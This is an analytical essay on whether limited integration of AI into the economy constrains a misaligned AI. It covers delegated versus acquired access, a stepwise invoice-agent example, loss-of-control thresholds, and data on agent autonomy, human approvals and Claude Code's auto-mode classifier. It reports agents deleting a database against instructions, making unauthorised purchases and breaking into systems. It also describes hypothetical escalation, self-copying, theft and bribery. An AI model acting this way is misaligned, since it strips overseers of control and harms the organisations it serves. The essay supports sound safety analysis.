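# Whether Limited Integration into the Economy Constrains a Misaligned AI

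## What a misaligned AI is, and what access means

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend. How much harm it could do depends partly on its abilities and partly on its access to computers, money, machines, and people who will act on what it produces. AI models have improved quickly in recent years, but companies, hospitals and governments have been slower to connect the models to their own systems and let them make decisions. People disagree about whether this slowness limits a misaligned AI. A system with few connections to the economy may have little to work with, or it may be able to get what it lacks by breaking into computers, working through people, or paying.

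A capable model in a chat window with no tools cannot open a web page, run a program or send a message. It can only produce text, which has no further effect unless the reader acts on it. If a company connects the same model to its payment system and authorizes it to pay suppliers, the model's knowledge and skill do not change. But if it has the same unintended goal in both settings, it can only mislead a reader in the chat window, while in the payment system it can move the company's money before anyone has read its output.

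### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

Definitions of misalignment differ slightly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It leaves open whether the intentions that count are the developer's, the user's or society's. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several other definitions, including two that differ on whether the term applies to goals or behaviour. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a system's goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith applies the term to behaviour that stems from a problem with the system's objectives. Defining misalignment by what the developer or operator intended is practical because nobody then has to settle what society wants before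 calling a system misaligned.

A misaligned system need not be dangerous under any of these definitions. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The word "pursue" describes a pattern in the system's behavior and does not imply that the system has experiences.

A system can acquire unintended goals in at least two ways, and Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment for each. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want (goal misspecification). In one study, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right but didn't make it right more often. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training (goal misgeneralisation). Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old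 spot.

Malfunction and misuse can look like misalignment from outside. Suppose the payment system sends £40,000 to a supplier to whom the company owes £4,000. If the model misread a decimal point, that is a malfunction. If a dishonest employee told it to overpay, that is misuse. If the developer rewarded the model for keeping supplier complaints low, and it learned in training that overpaid suppliers seldom complain, that is misalignment, because the software works as built but has the wrong goal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same distinctions in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Misuse involves a user's ill intent, while misalignment involves no ill intent from anyone. In an accident, a system fails to work as designed, whereas a misaligned system follows a design or instructions that fail to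 capture what people meant.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction and uses "pure malfunction" for the rest, which are called ordinary malfunctions above. Its example is a fault in the older language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which explained an unrelated word when asked about one very rare string of characters.

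How well a limit on access works depends partly on whether the harm comes from a mistake or from misalignment. A £5,000 payment limit blocks every larger payment caused by a misread decimal point, because nothing is trying to get around the limit. A misaligned system, like a dishonest employee, might keep trying after the limit had stopped it once. Google DeepMind argues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that standard engineering practices such as testing can greatly reduce mistakes when there is no adversary. The company therefore expects severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

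Misuse also differs in that the person misusing an AI already has access to bank accounts, contacts and the physical world. Slow integration therefore constrains misuse less than it might constrain a misaligned system acting alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause harm. They think that techniques that don't raise this risk are possible in principle.

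### Why a system with unintended goals might seek access

We can guess what would help a misaligned system without knowing its unintended goal, because money, computing power, information and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. A system that aims for few supplier complaints and one that aims for a high test score would both do better with more control over their surroundings, and both would fail if someone switched them off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of this idea, called instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

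The dispute is over whether agents will pursue power because it is useful for their goals. Thorstad argues that usefulness for one goal does not show this, because an agent may have other goals too. He accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that arguments for catastrophe need a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing what the agent wants. He concludes that the claim predicts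 more for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad also ran a small test. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models do not take goals as literally as in the old thought experiments. It is weak evidence about agents, because the test took place in a chat window, where the model gave up nothing by refusing and had no means of acting.

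Much of this argument concerns a stronger claim than the question of access requires. A system can be a problem for a bank without wanting power over humanity if, on some occasion, more access would help with what it is doing and nothing else in its goals weighs heavily enough against taking it. Thorstad himself remarks that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. Experiments and incidents can provide evidence about how often AI systems would do so and how far they would go.

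### Agents, integration and diffusion

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The model in the payment system is an agent, unlike the one in the chat window. Bengio and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition. Keeping oversight separate is more useful here, since a payment agent that needs a clerk's approval for every transfer is still an agent.

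Integration is the extent to which organisations have connected AI to their systems and handed it tasks and decisions. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the later steps have their own pace, because firms may have to reorganise, as factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric power paid off.

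AI can diffuse widely with little integration. A doctor who types a treatment plan into a chatbot and asks for objections adds to diffusion, but the chatbot isn't connected to the hospital's records and can't prescribe anything. The number of people who use AI is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how much a misaligned system could reach.

### Capability, access, permission and autonomy

Four properties of the payment agent are easy to run together, and each can change while the others stay fixed.

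Its capability is what it can do, such as reading an invoice, matching it to an order, noticing a discrepancy, and writing a correct payment instruction. These abilities come with the model, so the model in the chat window has them too.

Its access is the set of channels and resources through which it can affect the world. The company has connected it to the invoice mailbox, the list of suppliers and the bank. Each of these is an affordance, Stix and colleagues' term for a resource or opportunity in the environment that a system could use to act. They point out that a system's affordances determine how fully it can use its capabilities in a given setting. A model that writes persuasive letters cannot persuade anyone by email until somebody lets it send and receive email. Even a model confined to a chat window has some access, because it can affect the world through the person reading.

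Permission is authorisation to use an affordance within set limits. The payment agent may pay suppliers on an approved list, up to £5,000 at a time, but may not add suppliers to the list. A system can have access without permission, or the reverse. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system may be able to read posts on a social media site without having permission to publish any, or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. They recommend least privilege, the security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires.

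How the company enforces a permission matters a great deal. If the £5,000 limit is only a line in the agent's instructions, the agent's access is wider than its permission, and the limit holds only while the agent complies. If the bank's software rejects any larger payment, the limit holds whatever the agent's goals are, unless the agent can get past the software. A company that trusts its agent may see little reason to pay for the second kind of limit, even though it would need that limit if the agent were misaligned.

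Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person directing or approving each step. With the same £5,000 limit, a clerk might approve every payment or only look at a report once a month. Actual autonomy may also differ from nominal autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that requiring a person to approve every action usually removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a competitor with a less safe system wins. Some permissions also raise autonomy as a side effect. Stix and colleagues note that a system allowed to run any code on a machine can act without its user knowing.

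None of the four measures what is at stake, which depends on what the AI is connected to. Critical systems are those whose failure would cause widespread harm, such as power grids, payment networks, hospitals and weapons. The institution that uses an AI system is a poor guide to the stakes. Stix and colleagues contrast an AI system that scans old documents for an army with one that helps select targets. Both work for the military, but only the targeting system could do great damage by failing.

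### Delegated and acquired access

So far, the payment agent can reach only what the company has decided it should. This is delegated access, meaning access that people have deliberately given to an AI system. Acquired access is access that an AI system obtains without anyone authorising it. If the agent got from the payment system into payroll records that nobody had opened to it, its access to those records would be acquired.

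The main accounts of how people might lose control of AI already draw this distinction briefly. Bengio and colleagues say one necessary condition is that people deploy systems where the systems "have or can gain" the access to cause harm. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which a system has enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They identify a human-led route to this state, in which people grant broad access because they misjudge the system, want it to be more useful or fear falling behind a competitor, and an AI-led route, in which the system gets around the limits people have set.

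Real cases will often mix delegated and acquired access. If an agent deceives an employee into giving it a password, the access counts as acquired even though an employee provided it, because the organisation never decided to let the agent in. An agent might also use money it is authorised to spend to buy computing power that nobody meant it to have, in which case the money is delegated and the computing power is acquired. Delegated access can thus become a foothold from which a system gains more, so the amount of delegated access also affects what a system could acquire.

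If a misaligned AI could have only delegated access, the pace of integration would limit what it could do, and institutions would control that limit. To the extent that AI systems can acquire access that nobody delegated to them, the pace of integration determines only the access they start with. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems that nobody had given them access to, but one break-in does not show that a system could gain and keep everything it would need to do lasting harm.

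Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the process of gaining access is a safeguard, because organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. A system that took its instructions too literally would therefore fail early and be redesigned. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption in high-consequence work to stay slow, and think that defences around the model, such as least privilege and better-protected infrastructure, would also work against a misaligned AI.

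The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, makes the contrary case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to that essay. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. It considers ordinary controls valuable while AI systems remain close to human ability, but argues that they would fail against far more capable systems, much as a good password does little against a national intelligence service.

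## How access granted to an AI system turns into power

Narayanan and Kapoor, like the AI Futures Project, think ordinary controls do some good against AI systems of roughly human ability. The DAP framework from Stix and colleagues helps show what such controls can limit. It divides access into the deployment context, affordances and permissions that an organisation sets when it puts an AI system to work.

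### Deployment context and criticality

A deployment context combines a use case with the environment where the system carries it out. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if one would reasonably expect a malfunction there to do severe harm, and if the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure tends to set off others. They claim that malfunctions in these contexts are likely to have worse consequences, not that they happen more often. Their initial list includes critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The last is there because some researchers fear that AI systems working on AI could lead to explosive growth in capability. They would not let an AI system directly control nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

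Bengio and colleagues separate the criticality of a deployment environment, meaning the importance of the systems with which the AI interacts, from the access and permissions the AI has there. This is useful because an AI can have little access in a critical environment or broad access in an unimportant one. Software that reads a power grid's sensors but can't send a command works in a highly critical environment with very little access. An agent that runs a small web shop's cloud account works in an environment of no public importance, but it can rent machines and start programs on them. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a system with access to cloud infrastructure, unlike a customer-service chatbot, has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

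To guard against ordinary mistakes, a reviewer mostly needs to know how critical the organisation is. If the web shop's agent misconfigures something, the web shop goes down. But a misaligned agent could use the shop's rented machines for many things besides running the shop. A reviewer who asked only how important the organisation was would approve the shop's agent without further scrutiny, though a misaligned system might gain more from that position than from the one in the power grid.

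### One invoice agent, step by step

Suppose the company with the payment agent had started more cautiously, with an agent that only reconciles invoices. A clerk uploads invoices and purchase orders, and the agent lists the ones that don't match. Few people would call this high-stakes. If the agent has the same unintended goal as before, keeping supplier complaints low, it can leave an inflated invoice off the list, and the clerk may then pay it. It can do little else, and a clerk who checked a few invoices by hand might well notice the omission.

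The uploading is tedious, so the company connects the agent to the finance mailbox and lets it read everything there. The agent can now see payroll queries, contract negotiations, the name of the manager who approves exceptions, and any password someone has emailed. It can still act only through its list, so from outside nothing seems to have changed. Stix and colleagues consider a similar agent that manages an email inbox and suggest showing it only the current thread, though they admit that this makes it less useful.

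Next the company lets the agent send emails so that it can ask suppliers for missing paperwork. Because the agent can also read the mailbox, it can now send anything in it outside the company, and it can write to staff and suppliers in the company's name. In the inbox example, Stix and colleagues would have the user approve each message before it goes out, or let the agent attach files only from a folder that the user fills.

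The third addition, which looks clerical, lets the agent update suppliers' addresses and bank details when they change. Staff pay whatever account the record shows, so an agent that can edit the account number can redirect money without any permission to make payments. The effect of a permission depends on what other people and programs do with the result, so someone who looks only at the agent will miss it.

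Then the company lets the agent pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 at a time. Because the limit applies to each payment, an agent that makes 200 payments a day could send out £1 million daily, not the £5,000 the finance director may think is at risk. The list of approved suppliers restrains the agent less than it seems to, because the agent can already change where those suppliers' money goes.

Finally, the agent keeps running into badly formatted files, and the company lets it run its own code on the finance server to fix them. Before this, someone could have listed every kind of action open to the agent, but that is no longer possible because its code can do anything the server allows. The agent's access now includes the means of getting more access. Stix and colleagues give a comparable example in cloud computing, where an agent that can create accounts and manage credentials could allocate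 resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

Each of these steps had a sensible business reason, and a reviewer comparing each version with the previous one would have seen a small change. AI companies may have the same problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading developer governs the coding agents it uses internally. The documents describe the controls that enforce rules, such as access control and restricted environments for running code, but not who writes the rules. Code review, the only later check, judges single changes and misses their cumulative effect. The documents also name someone who may expand the scope of a deployment, but nobody who may reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have such people and not say so.

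The framework's remedy is to think through every action that each affordance makes possible, then apply least privilege. In the inbox example, the agent loses its internet connection, which it doesn't need to answer email, and its permission to delete messages, since archiving works as well and can be undone. For the invoice agent, the same reasoning would probably mean removing the rights to edit bank details and run code. The other additions are harder to refuse because they're most of the reason for having the agent.

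### Why the framework leaves the model out

The steps above leave out how clever the invoice agent is and how likely it is to have the wrong goal. Stix and colleagues think that a framework built on capabilities and propensities (what a system can do, and what it tends to do) would be ideal, but that officials couldn't use one yet. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities a system would need to escape control, or on what those capabilities consist of, for instance whether a system must be able to copy itself.

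AI developers also disagree on how much of a capability is too much. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial speed-up of AI progress compared with historical rates. A model could plausibly cross one and not the other. There is also no accepted way to add up several abilities that are each below their threshold. A company doesn't need to settle these questions to decide today whether its agent may read the mailbox.

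Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since tried to measure the inner factors. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, they scored 13 models on motive, capability and evasion of monitoring. The combined score correlated strongly (0.84) with failures in contained simulations, though the researchers designed the scenarios themselves.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in working only on factors outside the system. Restrictions make a system less useful, so the pressure to lift them grows as systems improve. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the restrictions in unforeseen ways.

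### Three degrees of loss of control

The harm an agent does with its access can range from a wrong payment to a catastrophe, and people use "loss of control" for very different points on that range. Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They arrive at three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
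- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. This is the $1 billion threshold that the US government set in 2011 for counting a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

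The categories come from a review of 130 works, in which the team found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Eight of these were classed as bounded loss of control and four as strict, and none fell below the $1.4 billion line. Real cases at the time of writing were all much smaller. In one, a coding system deleted a company's production database after being told to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when asked only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying. Stix and colleagues class both as deviation. In both, the system used access that people had given it, and the limit it broke was only an instruction or a trained habit.

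Two of the 12 scenarios roughly match the two kinds of access. In one, American utilities give control of the electricity grid to AI systems that turn out to optimise for the wrong target, causing an estimated $2.3 trillion or so in damage. In the other, an AI system breaks into other computers, runs copies of itself there, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve its code, causing an estimated $3 billion in damage. These estimates don't show that delegated access is more dangerous, because the $3 billion is a cautious reading of "billions" in the story, while the grid figure assumes that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet for three months.

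The method also can't show a harm that is severe but quickly stopped, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. They list such cases as a subject for further research. A misaligned system with only delegated access could plausibly cause this kind of harm, since it could do a great deal of damage before the organisation withdraws that access. Acquired access seems to matter most for persistence, because the company can't switch off an account it doesn't know exists, while it can switch off the invoice agent's bank connection in a minute.

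### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect that people will eventually give AI systems enough access to make bounded or strict loss of control possible. They call this a state of vulnerability, in which only a catalyst is missing, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

The definition covers a system that has already acquired the access, whether through people or by itself, and also one that "could independently acquire" it. Because of the second case, an organisation can't find out whether it is in a state of vulnerability just by auditing the access it has granted. An agent that can only read a mailbox might already qualify, if it were capable enough to use that to acquire the rest of the access. The organisation could even enter a state of vulnerability without changing any permissions, by replacing the agent's model with a better one. Stix and colleagues therefore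 want deployers to reassess the risk whenever the system or its surroundings change.

The clause also brings back the problem the framework was meant to avoid. Whether a system could acquire access depends on its capabilities, and Stix and colleagues explain why nobody can yet say which capabilities are enough. So an organisation can use the framework to limit the access it gives, but not to show that it is outside the state of vulnerability.

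Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state because capabilities will probably keep improving, and the rewards for using AI in high-stakes settings with broad permissions will grow along with them. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure on safeguards, which deployers may be tempted to cut when they are costly or slow to develop. Stix and colleagues argue that once society is in this state, loss of control will very probably follow at some point, because even a perfectly aligned system might malfunction and nobody can prove in advance that it won't. In their view, the most one could do is use monitoring, testing and emergency plans to keep the catalyst from taking effect for as long as the state lasts.

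The weak point of this argument is "at some point", because a risk that never falls to zero can still be small for a very long time. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of disaster gives about a 5 per cent chance over fifty years, while a 5 per cent yearly chance gives about 92 per cent. If the yearly chance kept falling fast enough as safeguards improved, the total might never get close to certainty. Stix and colleagues say that they don't estimate the rate. Their argument is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show whether slower integration would delay a disaster by a few years or a century.

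### Two routes and a simple model

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two pathways to catastrophe that correspond to delegated and acquired access. In the first, people deliberately put highly capable AI into critical systems such as power grids, financial systems or nuclear command, and then lose control of those systems. In the second, the AI integrates itself into a range of systems because doing so serves its goals. If both pathways are open, it is unclear how much narrowing the first would help.

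A small model makes the question more precise. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Take a misaligned system that is trying to get enough access to cause at least a bounded loss of control within some fixed period. Let d be the probability that it succeeds with access that people give it, and a the probability that it succeeds with access it acquires. Suppose that the two are independent. The delegated route fails with probability 1 − d and the acquired route with probability 1 − a, so both fail with probability (1 − d)(1 − a). The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

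1 − (1 − d)(1 − a).

Slower integration lowers d. The table shows the total for a system that is poor at acquiring access and for one that is good at it.

| | a = 0.02 | a = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.30 | 0.314 | 0.72 |
| d = 0.15 | 0.167 | 0.66 |
| d = 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

When a is 0.02, halving d from 0.30 to 0.15 nearly halves the total. When a is 0.60, the same cut lowers it only from 0.72 to 0.66. Reducing d reduces the total by 1 − a times as much, and the total cannot fall below a however small d becomes. The pace of integration therefore matters a lot if AI systems are bad at acquiring access, but a matters more if they are good at it. With d at 0.30, halving a from 0.60 to 0.30 lowers the total from 0.72 to 0.51.

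Nobody can currently assign real values to d and a. Carlucci and colleagues considered this kind of calculation for loss of control but abandoned it. They explain that it works better for cyberattacks by people, because analysts have a standard way to break those attacks into steps and decades of data on each step. For loss of control, there is no agreed list of steps, catastrophic cases have never happened, and tests of what AI systems tend to do are still immature. The model also leaves out passive loss of control, which Barrett and colleagues distinguish from the active kind and in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight even if no system works against them.

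The independence assumption is the part of the simple model most likely to mislead. A delegated foothold often makes acquisition easier, as the invoice agent's mailbox and its right to run code could. When it does, slower integration lowers a as well as d. If halving d to 0.15 also lowered a from 0.60 to 0.40, the total would fall from 0.72 to 0.49 rather than to 0.66. The simple model therefore understates how much limited integration can constrain a system that needs a foothold.

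A second kind of dependence has the opposite effect. The same weakness, such as poor monitoring, might let both routes succeed, in which case closing one route achieves less than the formula suggests. If d is 0.30 and a is 0.60, and the delegated route would succeed only in situations where the acquired route would too, the total is 0.60 and halving d changes nothing. To tell which kind of dependence matters more, one would need to know whether each AI system that obtained unauthorised access started from authorised access.

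## How much access and autonomy AI agents have been given

How much a misaligned AI could do with delegated access depends on how much access people have given it. Nobody keeps a public register of this, so researchers have relied on available evidence such as one developer's logs, public software repositories, and surveys of programmers.

### What can be counted

After its last change, the invoice agent could read the finance mailbox, send email, edit supplier records, pay suppliers and run its own code. An outsider with the right data could measure its access and autonomy in at least five ways. In the table, a tool call is a single use of a tool, such as one payment.

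| Measure | What it would record for the invoice agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available | Five tools | The limits on each tool, and whether the agent ever uses it |
| Tool calls | Every email, edit and payment | How the calls add up, and any access the agent hasn't used |
| Approvals | How many actions a clerk approved | Whether the clerk read them |
| Running time | Minutes of work between instructions | What the agent did in those minutes |
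| Reversibility | The share of actions that someone could undo | Whether anyone would notice in time to undo them |

An AI agent could redirect a supplier's money by editing the account number on record. This edit can look low-risk because it takes a second, a clerk might approve it as routine, and anyone with access could change it back.

Measures that rely on logs miss access that an agent has but hasn't used. If an invoice agent is allowed to run code on the finance server but doesn't do so for a year, its log looks the same as the log of an agent without that permission. A misaligned system could use this access as well as the access that appears in its log.

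### How long agents run and who stops them

The most detailed figures on agents in use come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably link the API calls into sessions.

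Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its own staff's use is consistent with this. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If Anthropic is right, agents are limited partly by people's habits, which can change without a new model. But the 99.9th percentile reflects only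 a tiny share of use, and it fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of Claude Code users was growing quickly.

METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this estimate isn't comparable with its own figure, which measures how long the model ran, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the gap between ability and use.

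When Anthropic studied Claude Code, users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor Claude instead of approving each action, so they don't necessarily give up oversight.

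The interruptions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). People who interrupt for these reasons are mostly watching whether the work is going well, and they might not notice an action that goes smoothly but that Claude should not have taken.

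Claude also stopped on its own, and about 12 per cent of those stops were to ask for missing credentials or access. Limited delegated access did constrain the agent in those cases, but that depended on the agent asking, and a misaligned agent might try to get access another way.

Anthropic had Claude label each call in the API sample. About 80 per cent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Humans appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex.

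These numbers cover only one provider's customers. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent. But customers may also review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't see, which would raise the share. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests. It suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security evaluations, and it doesn't know whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

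The sample counts individual calls, so a coding agent that edits a hundred files counts a hundred times, while an agent that makes one large transfer counts once. The 0.8 per cent is therefore a share of activity and a poor guide to how many deployments can do something irreversible, though it still comes to about 8,000 calls. A random sample might also include one of the invoice agent's payments, which would be within its limit, but miss the daily total. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group of actions that too few customers perform, so a rare but critical use could be left out.

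Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June follow-up, examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt set off an average of around ten actions, and sometimes over 100. Prompts from people whom the labelling model rated as experts in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

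The people who let Claude do the most per instruction also seem best able to check the result, which is somewhat reassuring. However, execution decisions include which commands to run, so Claude mostly chooses how much of its access to use. The sample also leaves out non-interactive use, when a person is least likely to be watching. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity.

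### What agents' tools let them do

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford counted the tools that developers have built for agents with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Filtering cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, all from November 2024 to February 2026.

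A language model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools, such as internet search, read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse information. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning independently sorted samples and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

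Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 per cent among tools published by registered companies. The main cause was the spread of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Such access, like the invoice agent's right to run code, is harder to limit by listing what the agent may do. Stein points out that the risks of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency are clear, while a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware.

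A download records that someone installed a server, but Stein could not observe whether an agent then used its tools. Downloads also exclude servers that run remotely or that companies copy to their own systems. Stein thinks they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run routinely.

The method also treats one installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has two tools that read a calendar and eight that change it, someone who installs it only to check their appointments adds two downloads to perception and eight to action. Some of the rise in the action share could therefore come from which servers are popular and how their developers bundle tools, even if agents act no more often. The trend is good evidence that agents increasingly have tools that can change things, but much weaker evidence about how often they use them.

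Stein scored the stakes by matching each tool to an occupation in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. O\*NET includes scores from 0 to 100 based on workers' answers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein counted scores above 75 as high stakes and those from 50 to 75 as medium. Most action tools were medium stakes, matched to jobs such as computer systems administration.

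This method scores the stakes of the job a tool is used in, not of the actions the tool takes. Stein notes that medical tools tend to process images and can't prescribe drugs, so the job's score can overstate the stakes of what the tool does. The score could also be too low. A tool that can run any command might be rated medium stakes because system administrators use it, but its real stakes would depend on the machine it runs on.

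Finance was the exception, with far more action tools in high-stakes jobs than the overall pattern predicted. The number of public servers that could execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase roughly matched the growth in all public tools, which was about 36-fold over the same period. Stein is more concerned that a growing number of tools let agents send cryptocurrency directly, with less regulatory oversight and fewer ways to reverse a transfer. The server count doesn't measure how many agents have a funded account or how much money they move.

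### How people decide what to allow

The human approvals in these figures provide oversight only to the extent that the people giving them pay attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 61.7 per cent said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent said they would never give it full administrator rights.

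These lines are sensible, but read-only access can still expose a lot, as it did with the invoice agent's mailbox. Only 47.7 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' participants said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Real attention could be lower, because the study recruited through personal contacts and social media, and people may overstate how careful they are.

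Most evidence on how much autonomy people give AI agents in practice comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see, but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably for routine commands.

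Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment where their own files weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at their jobs. The environment is less likely to explain the decline, because it was the same throughout.

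Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules are broader than they look in the settings. A rule that allows any Python program, for instance, allows almost anything the computer can do.

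Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier, a separate program that judges each action, blocks those it considers destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw. Apollo Research then attacked it with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and it still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. In late October Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

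The change makes Anthropic's earlier measures harder to interpret. An action approved automatically in January 2026 had probably not been checked at all, while one in September may have passed a classifier that catches more than people do. A higher share of automatic approval could now coincide with tighter limits. The limit now depends on how well the classifier works against an agent that is trying to get past it, rather than on a tired user, and Apollo's synthetic attacks test this only in part.

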